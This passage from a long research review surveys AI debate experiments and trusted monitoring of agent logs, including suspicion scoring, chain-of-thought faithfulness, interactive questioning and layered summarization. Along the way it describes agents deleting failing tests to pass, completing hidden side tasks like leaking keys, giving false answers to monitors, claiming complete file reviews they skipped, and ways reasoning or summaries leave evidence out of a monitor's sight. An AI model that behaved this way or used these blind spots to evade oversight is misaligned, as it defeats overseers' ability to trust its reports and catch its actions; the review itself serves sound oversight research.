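| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% | 16% |
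| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge but remained significant. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected almost no additional correct ones.

According to Elasky and colleagues, such a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and a judge that checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the last two rows, where the critics were no better than the judges. Once a critic had spoken, those judges also did much less checking of their own and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. With only five pairs of models, the study can't show which condition matters more, or whether both failures only reflect that the models in those rows are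 less capable. Their updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds maths problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

To find out which part of the debate helps, the researchers removed everything after the opening statements, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. For the three pairs that had benefited from debate, the verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The gain came almost entirely from the critic's independent opinion. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the gain, so the additional computation can't explain it there.

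In theory, debate's power comes from later turns, because the PSPACE result needs the number of turns to grow with the size of the question. But if a program fails on a particular input, one message can point that out. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no effect from extra turns, and suggest that the problems they used may have been too simple to need them.

Rebuttals may matter more for a judge who can't solve the problem alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts. Letting the first debater answer the critic brought no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped with a deliberately weakened one, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved without the extra turn. In the hidden-story experiments, however, extra rounds made weak judges worse. Those judges also couldn't see the story, so they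 couldn't check the additional arguments against it.

### When a few checks make the judge worse

An informal experiment on an online forum found that a judge who couldn't read the evidence did worse when allowed to check a few claims. A language model wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with one assigned the wrong answer. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of Llama, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular claim.

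The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | Smaller judge (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the twenty-question figure, which is based on 39. For the larger judge, two questions raised the number of successful lies from about 6 to about 30.

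The author read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of those with the larger judge, the model answering the questions had said that a true claim by the honest debater was false. In one case, the judge asked whether someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The model answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed", because the text said that the penalty was paid and didn't mention a dispute. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on everything else.

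These numbers may not generalise. The larger judge was right 98% of the time even when it couldn't check anything and a dishonest debater could invent facts. This suggests that the debaters lied badly or that the correct answers sounded better. The author didn't test how well the judge could guess from the two answers alone. The three debates about each question aren't independent, and for the smaller judge the increase from a single question is small enough to be chance. Many of the larger judge's mistakes came from the fallible checking model. A tool that compares a quotation with the text, like the one Khan and colleagues used, wouldn't make that error.

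But a working tool wouldn't stop a judge from being impressed by a true but irrelevant claim. If the engineer opens one step of the billing log and finds that the defender described it correctly, she learns very little about the other 4,999 steps.

### When there is nothing to quote

Many real-world disputes are about facts for which the debaters have no agreed text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, relied on their own knowledge and wrote up to 100 words per turn. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

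Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, and it is far below the 88% that people reached in the debates with verified quotations. The missing quotations may explain part of this difference, as may the choice of topics and the false beliefs that many judges started with.

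Groups did somewhat better. When several people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that wasn't statistically significant.

### Is hidden text a fair stand-in for a gap in ability?

Kenton and colleagues call a judge who can't see the text "artificially" limited, because a superhuman system would differ from people in more than what it has read. Their results support this concern, since the clear gains over a judge working alone were on tasks with a hidden article.

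The newer pixel study gives a theoretical reason. A judge with unlimited reasoning power who sees only four cells doesn't need anyone to argue, because she can work out every argument from those cells herself. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't work out what it implies. Experiments that hide the evidence may therefore test how well debaters select it, and reveal little about whether their reasoning helps the judge.

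An overseer who has time to read only fifty steps of a log, though, does face the problem of missing text, so the experiments are closer to her situation than to the oversight of a superhuman mathematician. The remaining differences mostly make her task harder. The stories were short enough to read in one sitting, and each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Nobody in the debate had written the story, whereas an agent or its software may have written the log.

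The results also depend on how evenly matched the two debaters are. Developers had trained most of the language models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so two copies of one model are not equally strong when one has to lie. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed a strategy for deceiving the judge. If the dishonest debaters in an experiment lie badly, the judge's high accuracy is weak evidence that it would do well against more skilled ones.

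The judge's ability seems to matter a great deal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable judges did better in its debates, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. This is encouraging for an overseer who can get a better judge but can't weaken the system being overseen. The paper mentions that debaters might cooperate against the judge, but this result doesn't cover that case.

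In the debates about hidden stories, articles and images, both debaters could see everything the judge could not, so these experiments don't measure how much accuracy the engineer would lose if the debater attacking the agent's work couldn't see the customer files either.

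## Which parts of an agent's record does a trusted monitor need?

A coding agent usually works without an opponent to point out its mistakes. The engineer who has to approve its changes to the billing software can instead give the log to a trusted monitor and ask whether anything looks wrong. The monitor's developer decides in advance which parts of the log the monitor receives, so the agent has less influence over what the monitor sees than over its own closing message. The exception is the agent's reasoning, which the agent writes itself, while the surrounding software logs each tool call.

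### From a record to a flag

The monitor reads the parts of the agent's record it is given, such as tool calls and their outputs, and produces a suspicion score. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor flags the run. The developer sets the threshold by testing the monitor on harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues allowed it to flag at most 10% of these. After a flag, the software stops the agent before its next action, or a person reviews the run.

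The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the same two responses, automated safeguards and human review. Only a monitor that reads a run as it happens can stop an action. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* read finished runs, so their flags can only lead to a review afterwards.

The form of a monitor's score can greatly affect its performance. The same paper measures how well monitors rank bad runs above harmless ones when the false-alarm rate is at most 20%, on a scale where guessing gets 0.1 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 0.27 when it answered only yes or no, which gives the developer no threshold to adjust. Averaging five such answers raised this to about 0.50, and a single score from 1 to 10 raised it to 0.91.

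A threshold doesn't help if the monitor gives too many harmless runs the highest score. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one part read the untrusted material and another gave the verdict. For one type of misuse, it gave about a quarter of the harmless runs a 10, so they had to either accept false alarms on those runs or switch the monitor off.

### Two runs that look the same

Zhao's point about incomplete logs also applies to trusted monitors, which cannot distinguish two runs if the parts they see are identical. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test in two runs. In one, it reasons that the test covers a feature the company has dropped. In the other, it reasons that deleting the test is the quickest way to make the remaining tests pass. If the runs are otherwise identical and the monitor sees only actions, it receives the same text both times, so it will flag both runs equally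 often, however capable it is.

A monitor can do well on tests and still miss such cases. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad run above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a fifth of the bad runs look the same to the monitor as harmless runs, and it scores all the other bad runs above every harmless one. Its AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. But if its threshold flags 1% of harmless runs, it flags only 1% of the bad runs that look harmless.

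In the agent system Pramod and colleagues describe, the agent and the user can see every message, while a tool or an outside party can see only those it has sent or received. A mail server that forwards a customer table therefore has no record that the agent took it from a confidential database. The monitor may read everything, but its designer can show it less.

When several agents work together, it also matters whose record the monitor reads. If a coordinating agent splits a harmful job among five helpers, each helper's record may look harmless. Pramod and colleagues point out that the coordinator's record contains all five requests, which makes it the natural one to watch. A company that controls only one helper doesn't have that record.

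### Actions, reasoning or both

Monitors can do fairly well without any reasoning text. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* tested them on 7,500 runs in simulated work environments. In half of the runs, the agent had secretly received a harmful side task. The best monitors from the paper's two main searches scored 0.85 and 0.87 on a scale where guessing scores 0.1. These scores cover only side tasks that the agent completed. The researchers excluded the other 49% of side-task runs because they couldn't tell a failed attempt from no attempt.

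They also compared monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning, but describe the result only in words. Access helped when the agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. This is what one would expect from the example of the deleted test. However, these agents had been told to do the side task, and an agent may be more likely to write down an instruction than an aim nobody gave it.

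The reasoning can also leave out what influenced the agent. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions along with cues about what the user wanted to hear (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*). In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling refugees, and the cue reveals the user's political leaning. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

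Averaged over the models, between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference in each of the four conditions. In the reasoning behind these answers, all 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of all answers given with a cue that followed the preference without such a record was higher for tool results in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points.

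Two monitors then tried to detect when a model had adopted the preference. Adding the model's reasoning helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the cue came from. It detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the cue was in the user's message. Coding agents get much of their information from files and tool results, so their situation is closer to the one where the reasoning helped GPT-5.6-Luna least.

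The study shows that a monitor can read all the reasoning and find no record of the decision it is looking for. However, these models weren't hiding a harmful plan, and the study didn't test whether the written reasoning caused the answers.

### Reading the latest message or everything so far

What the monitor sees also depends on how far back it can read. Pramod and colleagues compared several monitor designs on about 6,200 artificial transcripts with two kinds of misuse. In the first, a user splits a harmful job into requests that look innocent. In the second, the agent follows a malicious instruction in a tool result, such as an email.

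They measured whether a monitor's first flag was timely, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email that tricks employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted harmless work, and one at message 71 would have come too late.

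The table shows the results for monitors based on Gemma 4 26B:

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUROC, split requests | AUROC, malicious tool results | Flagged in time, split requests | Flagged in time, malicious tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Everything so far | The intent behind all the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
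| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Quotations that another model picks from everything so far | The quotations | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

On malicious tool results, the question put to the monitor mattered more than the amount of text it could read. The second and third monitors could read the same text, but one did no better than chance while the other was almost perfect. In the harmless runs, the agent received the same kind of malicious instruction and ignored it. A monitor that rates how suspicious the whole conversation sounds finds the instruction in both kinds of run, so to tell them apart it has to check what the agent did next.

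The last row supports a finding by Arike and others, which Pramod and colleagues cite, that monitors often do better when they see less. But this design still depends on a model that has read everything to supply the quotations.

The best design flagged only half of the split requests in time, and most of its other flags came too early. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same runs they tested. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the figures for split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average. With most models, monitors that rated actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, so an engineer would have to review many cases in which the agent behaved well.

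Rereading everything so far after each message also takes a lot of compute. For a log of 5,000 messages of similar length, the monitor would process the equivalent of about 12.5 million messages, instead of 5,000 if it read each message once.

### Stopping an error before the conclusion

A monitor that reads an agent's steps as they are written can't use what comes later. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limit using 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Three AI models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and the errors were their own. Physicists and language models had located the first false step in each faulty solution, and eight other models acted as monitors.

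When the monitors read a whole solution, their average balanced accuracy was 63.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing gives 50%. When they received the solution one step at a time and had to judge each step as it arrived, balanced accuracy fell to 61.4%, and the share of faulty solutions in which they found the exact step with the error fell from 26% to 20%.

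DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the weaker monitors, wrongly flagged about 82% of the sound solutions when it read them step by step and 92% when it read them whole, so stepwise reading didn't cause its high error rate. Fable 5, the strongest of the eight monitors, wrongly flagged only about 3% step by step. Stepwise reading is therefore usable for short records if the monitor is good enough.

Long records are harder to monitor because every assessment is another chance for a false alarm. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps will flag about 18% of harmless ten-step records. To keep false alarms to 10% on clean logs as long as the billing log, the engineer would need a monitor that wrongly flags only about one harmless step in 47,000.

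### When the monitor knows the right answer

When Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the correct final answer as trusted extra information, the monitors' average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the monitor only had to compare two results. In the 24 solutions that had a false step but a correct final answer, the share of errors the monitors found fell by 8 percentage points, a difference that could be chance.

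The researchers then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors' flagging rate for these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step without help. In 55% of these cases, it passed the solution after being told that the wrong answer was correct.

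A passing test suite is a similar piece of information for the engineer. A monitor that is told all tests passed may review the steps less critically, which is a problem if the agent deleted the test that would have failed. She could have the monitor score the steps before it is given the test results, and again afterwards. If the score drops sharply, she can check whether anything in the steps justifies the change.

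### Can questions replace missing text?

A monitor that doesn't understand something could ask the agent about it instead of reading more. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a monitor do this while the agent was working. After each completed tool call, the monitor either asked a question or waited. The monitor knew the user's task, but not whether the agent also had a harmful side task, such as leaking a password-like key while emailing meeting agendas. It couldn't block anything, and the agent could ignore its questions.

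The main experiment covered ten simulated office tasks and five agents, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the monitor. The table shows how often agents completed the side task:

| What the monitor did | Side task completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although the agent expected questions | 46.0% |
| Asked frequent general questions | 44.4% |
| Asked about actions that seemed unclear or worrying | 29.3% |
| Asked frequently about the agent's actions | 20.7% |

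The reduction from 46.0% to 20.7% has a wide margin of error, from about 9 to 43 percentage points, but two further rounds gave similar results. In runs without a side task, the monitor's questions, almost ten on average, also lowered the share of users' tasks that agents completed by about 9 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain.

Shan and colleagues also varied what the monitor saw. Across three monitors, the monitor's questions reduced side tasks more when it saw the agent's reasoning, with or without the actions, than when it saw only the actions. A monitor that sees more of the agent's planning can presumably ask about it more directly.

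The monitor's questions changed what agents did, but the agents' answers were a poor substitute for missing evidence. The researchers showed other models the record up to the first question, then added the question, and then added the answer. Seeing the question helped these models distinguish agents with a side task from those without one, because it pointed to the behaviour that had prompted it. Seeing the answer did not consistently help further. When the instructions allowed agents to deceive, 27% to 30% of checkable answers contained a provable falsehood. The monitor also asked questions only after an action was complete, so asking about a copied customer table could not prevent the copying.

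Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when an exchange of questions and answers counts as evidence. In their example, a conference organiser wants to check an AI-written schedule for conflicts. Before the conversation begins, she lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the keynote runs until 10:30 and the same speaker's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails regardless of the model's answer.

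The organiser needs two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that she carries out a check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

She multiplies these limits for all the checks so far and accepts the claim once the product is at or below the risk she is willing to take, such as 5%. She rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below the chosen risk, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

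The rule can take more work than checking every requirement once. With 20 requirements, a schedule with one conflict passes a random check 95% of the time, so q is 0.95. If the organiser gets 99% of her checks right, she needs 60 passes to get the risk down to 5%. Even if the model answers perfectly, she is then guaranteed only about a 55% chance of accepting a good schedule (0.99^60).

Random questions work much better when each one is likely to expose a false claim. Freivalds' test, for example, checks a claimed product of two large matrices. The checker multiplies the claimed product by a random vector of zeros and ones, then multiplies the same vector by the two original matrices in turn and compares the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so its chance of passing five independent checks is at most one in 32.

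The engineer may still want to follow up on something suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this if she makes a random check with a fixed probability in each round and counts only the random checks as guaranteed evidence. Asking the agent why it opened the customer table doesn't count, because nobody knows how often a false explanation would be caught. She could count a check that asks the agent for a randomly chosen step and compares the answer with a stored log, though with 5,000 steps this is again only a spot check.

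### Can an overseer rely on visible reasoning?

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* argues that faithfulness and monitorability have to be tested separately, though people often assume that faithful reasoning is useful for oversight. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the model's output, and a behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it in new cases better than a simple baseline can.

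In the paper's first study, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that was linked to identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's answer in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but its ratings were right only 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always saying "correct".

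Across three models, the jury recognised only four of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it missed, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. A complete view therefore doesn't help much if the monitor can't judge what it reads.

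The second study had the opposite result. A monitor detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the effect. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even useful.

Visible reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these findings for a wider audience.

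One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. Deciding to delete an inconvenient test takes much less thought, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything about the decision.

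According to 凤凰网, newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. This is still difficult for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words, so their reasoning should remain most informative for long and difficult plans. The tests don't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

This suggests treating the agent's reasoning and actions differently. If the reasoning mentions a plan to copy customer data, the monitor should flag the run even if the actions look harmless. But if the reasoning is reassuring or mentions no such plan, that shouldn't lower a high suspicion score based on the actions. The engineer could do this by having one monitor read only the actions and another read both, then reviewing any run that either monitor flags. This would cause more false alarms, on up to 10% of harmless runs if each monitor flags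 5% of them.

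## Can overseers be stacked, each reading only a report from the one below?

A log of 5,000 steps may be too long for one monitor to read well, just as it is too long for the engineer. Recursive monitoring divides the work among layers of models. Each layer shortens the text before passing it on, so the next layer never sees what was left out.

In the simplest arrangement, one model reads the first hundred steps and writes a summary. It then reads that summary with the next hundred steps, updates it, and continues to the end of the log. In a tree of summaries, separate models report on the log's fifty blocks of a hundred steps, and another model condenses their reports into a page. When a trusted monitor is too weak to judge a system, a chain of increasingly capable overseers can bridge the gap. The monitor checks a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one.

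| Arrangement | What passes upward | What the next layer can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Running summary | One summary, rewritten after each block | Anything that one rewriting drops |
| Tree of summaries | A report on each block, then a report on the reports | Anything missing from a block's report |
| Chain of increasingly capable overseers | The judgement that the next system is trustworthy | The weaker overseer's mistakes about whom to trust |

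A running summary makes it easier to connect distant events. If the agent opens the customer table in block 3 and uploads a file in block 40, a model reading block 40 with the summary can see why the upload matters. In a tree, the model reads block 40 without the summary, so the upload looks ordinary and the model may not mention it. Nagarajan and colleagues cite work by Kale and others in which combining the two arrangements helped weaker models monitor stronger agents.

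### How often does the decisive fact reach the top?

Suppose each layer has a 90% chance of keeping the fact that the agent copied the customer table. If the layers' omissions are independent, the fact survives four layers 66% of the time (0.9^4), and a two-layer tree over the fifty-block log keeps it 81% of the time. A running summary is much worse for early events, because a fact from the first block has to survive fifty versions of the summary. The chance of that is about 0.5% if each version has a 90% chance of keeping the fact, and 61% if each has a 99% chance.

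Using two independent readers per layer helps a lot, provided that the next layer receives both reports. If each reader misses a fact 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time, so it survives four layers 96% of the time (0.99^4). If the two readers always miss the same facts, the second adds nothing and the survival rate is 66%, the same as with one reader. If half of each reader's omissions are shared, the rate is about 81%.

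The layers can also share a blind spot. If the same model writes every summary and always drops the same 10% of facts, the other 90% reach the top however many layers there are. But the engineer will never learn the missing facts, even if she repeats the whole review, and an agent that knew which facts were dropped could hide its misbehaviour among them.

### When every report has to be right

Some questions depend on all the reports at once. If the engineer asks how much money the agent spent, a single wrong subtotal makes the answer wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for such cases. A task splits into b parts, each part splits into b more, and so on for d levels. An answer is right only if all b answers below it are right and the step that combines them is right too, which has probability p_c. With independent errors, the chance that the final answer is right is

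r(d) = p_c × r(d−1)^b,

where r(0) is the chance of a right answer for one of the smallest parts.

In Aksu's example, each task splits into three, each of the smallest parts has a 55% chance of being right, and p_c is 0.9. The final answer has a 15% chance of being right with one level, 0.3% with two, and less than one in ten million with three. Better models only delay this decline. If both probabilities were 99%, the final answer would be right only 30% of the time after four levels. A single harmful step is easier to report, because only the reports on the path from its own block to the top have to mention it.

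Checking each answer before it moves up can prevent the collapse, but only if the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if a check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. An answer that starts with a 55% chance of being right has an 83% chance after passing one check and 95% after two. A tree with three branches and four levels contains 121 answers, and Aksu calculates that seven such checks on each give at least a 99% chance that all of them are right.

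A right answer passes all seven checks only 21% of the time, and the models would have to produce about nine answers for each one that passes.

The checks must also make independent errors, which is hard to achieve with summaries. Aksu proves that checks relying on the same evidence can't lead to a better decision than the best one that evidence allows. If seven models compare the engineer's page with the fifty block reports, they can find mistakes in the page but not a step that the block reports omit. To find that step, at least one of them has to read the log.

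Having more copies of a model vote on the answer has a similar limit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the combined vote of a thousand copies is only about as stable as that of ten independent voters.

### What does one layer lose in practice?

Nagarajan and colleagues tested ledgers, a single layer of summary written before anyone knows which rules a reader will check. They used 900 stored agent runs and eight sets of rules. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote the ledgers, then checked the rules against either the ledger or the full record. Checking the ledger was significantly more accurate than checking the full record on four of the eight sets, with no significant difference on the others.

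The table shows the AUROC for three of these sets and for a separate test on agents that operate a computer:

| What the reader had to find | Ledger | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action, such as a purchase | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| A combination of facts, such as an email to someone the user never mentioned | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| A forbidden action in customer service, described in plain words | 0.92 | 0.77 |
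| Sabotage by an agent operating a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

A ledger can't contain more evidence than the record, so the gains must come from making the evidence easier to find. Two further results fit this explanation. When the model listed the relevant actions in the full record before deciding, the difference was no longer significant. And when the researchers gave it both the ledger and a full log of the agent's actions, its AUROC for combinations of facts fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

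Ledgers also save tokens when there are several rules to check. In the longer runs, checking one rule took about 2,100 tokens with a ledger and 30,000 with the full record. Writing the ledger takes more tokens than one full reading, so it saves nothing if there is only one rule to check. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the record each time.

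However, the ledgers lost many details. The prose ledgers recorded the recipient, amount or file together with the action for 71% of the 611 successful actions that involved one. Ledgers with fixed sections, written by the same model, did so for only 30%. One of these merged ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount, so a reader couldn't use it to check a spending limit. If four layers each kept 71% of such details, only about a quarter would reach the top, though later layers might lose less because they have less text to condense.

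The lost details mattered most when the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs, as it was for the computer-operating agents. On rules about the content of messages, the AUROC was also 0.13 lower with ledgers than with the full record. In a telecom test where customers could use tools themselves, ledgers often left out whether the customer or the agent had taken an action, which caused false alarms.

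All of these problems could affect the engineer's question about customer data, since the answer may depend on what was in a file and who moved it. Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original records and having a person read them before any serious decision. They didn't test agents that try to make the writer leave something out.

### Who notices what a report leaves out?

A common safeguard is to have each report cite the original record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system with two layers of summaries that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models. The first layer condenses each interaction, which can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The second reads up to hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a report that cites representative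 interactions.

The second layer can find patterns that aren't visible in a single interaction. One request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test, but many such requests may come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures are averages over a varied sample, so the summaries of harmful interactions may have been less complete. The second layer was harder to assess. Reviewers started with its report, and if they agreed that it indicated misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

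This procedure is good at catching false accusations, because a reviewer can open the evidence for them. It is much less useful against omissions, because if the report doesn't mention the misuse, the reviewer has no reason to open anything. An engineer could instead pick a few blocks at random and have a second model reread them. She would probably miss any given omission, but would learn roughly how often the reports leave out something important.

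In debate, the opponent is responsible for finding omissions. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a question depends on many pieces of evidence, one debater can summarise them and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a method that Christiano and others had proposed. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. The system can split the easier questions in the same way, and developers train it on the results. Irving and colleagues consider the two methods approximately equivalent. In theory, both can solve the problems in PSPACE, and amplification does so through recursion of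 polynomial depth.

Amplification and debate differ mainly in who asks the questions. Amplification has an Answerer, a Questioner that proposes smaller questions, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Questioner learns to imitate questions that people ask, whereas a debater learns to find whatever will make the opponent lose. Suppose a block report mentions that the agent moved 41 files to a backup server, but not that one of them was the customer table. A Questioner discovers this only if it asks what was in the files. An attacker in a debate that has read the log can quote the step that moved the table.

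Because of this difference, debate also needs fewer layers. Amplification needs a tree with about ten levels to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing two at a time, while a debate needs only two statements, as in the Alaska and Bali example. Irving and colleagues note that developers could remove this advantage by training the Questioner to expose the Answerer's mistakes.

A chain of summaries has neither an opponent nor a Questioner unless its designer adds one. The upper layers need a reason to reopen the record as well as permission. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, almost all by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. No agent acted on this evidence in 88% of those cases, and in most of these it was in an agent's input but the agent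 never mentioned it. A language model did the analysis, and people haven't yet repeated it as a check. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin of the failure within one step of theirs. These agents were also doing tasks, not overseeing others, so a dedicated monitor might do better.

Wang and colleagues also report an experiment in which Zhou and others introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams organised as a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3% of their tasks, compared with 53% for teams without layers, where the evidence could still reach the other agents by another route. This is a reason for the engineer to let any model in the tree warn her directly.

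Omissions are especially hard to notice in a report presented as complete. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. If the next layer condenses such a report to "no problems found", the engineer can't tell whether a model read the steps and found them harmless or never opened them. The surrounding software could record which steps each model opened and attach the list to the final report, so the engineer wouldn't have to rely on the models' own accounts of what they read.

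### Can a weak overseer reach a much stronger system step by step?

A trusted monitor may be unable to judge the work of a much more capable system, even with the complete record. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* analyses a chain of overseers as a possible solution. A weak but trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one.

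The analysis uses Elo ratings, which predict the winner of a chess game from the difference between two players' ratings. Here the game is between an overseer with rating E_G and a system that tries to escape oversight, with rating E_H. The overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The overseer has to win at every step, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the win probabilities at each step.

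Shorter steps make each game easier, but they also create more games to lose. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Then the best number of steps depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable:

| Steps | Success if the game favours the overseer by 400 points | Success if it favours neither side |
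|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain can therefore only extend an existing advantage. If the game favours neither side, adding steps makes failure more likely.

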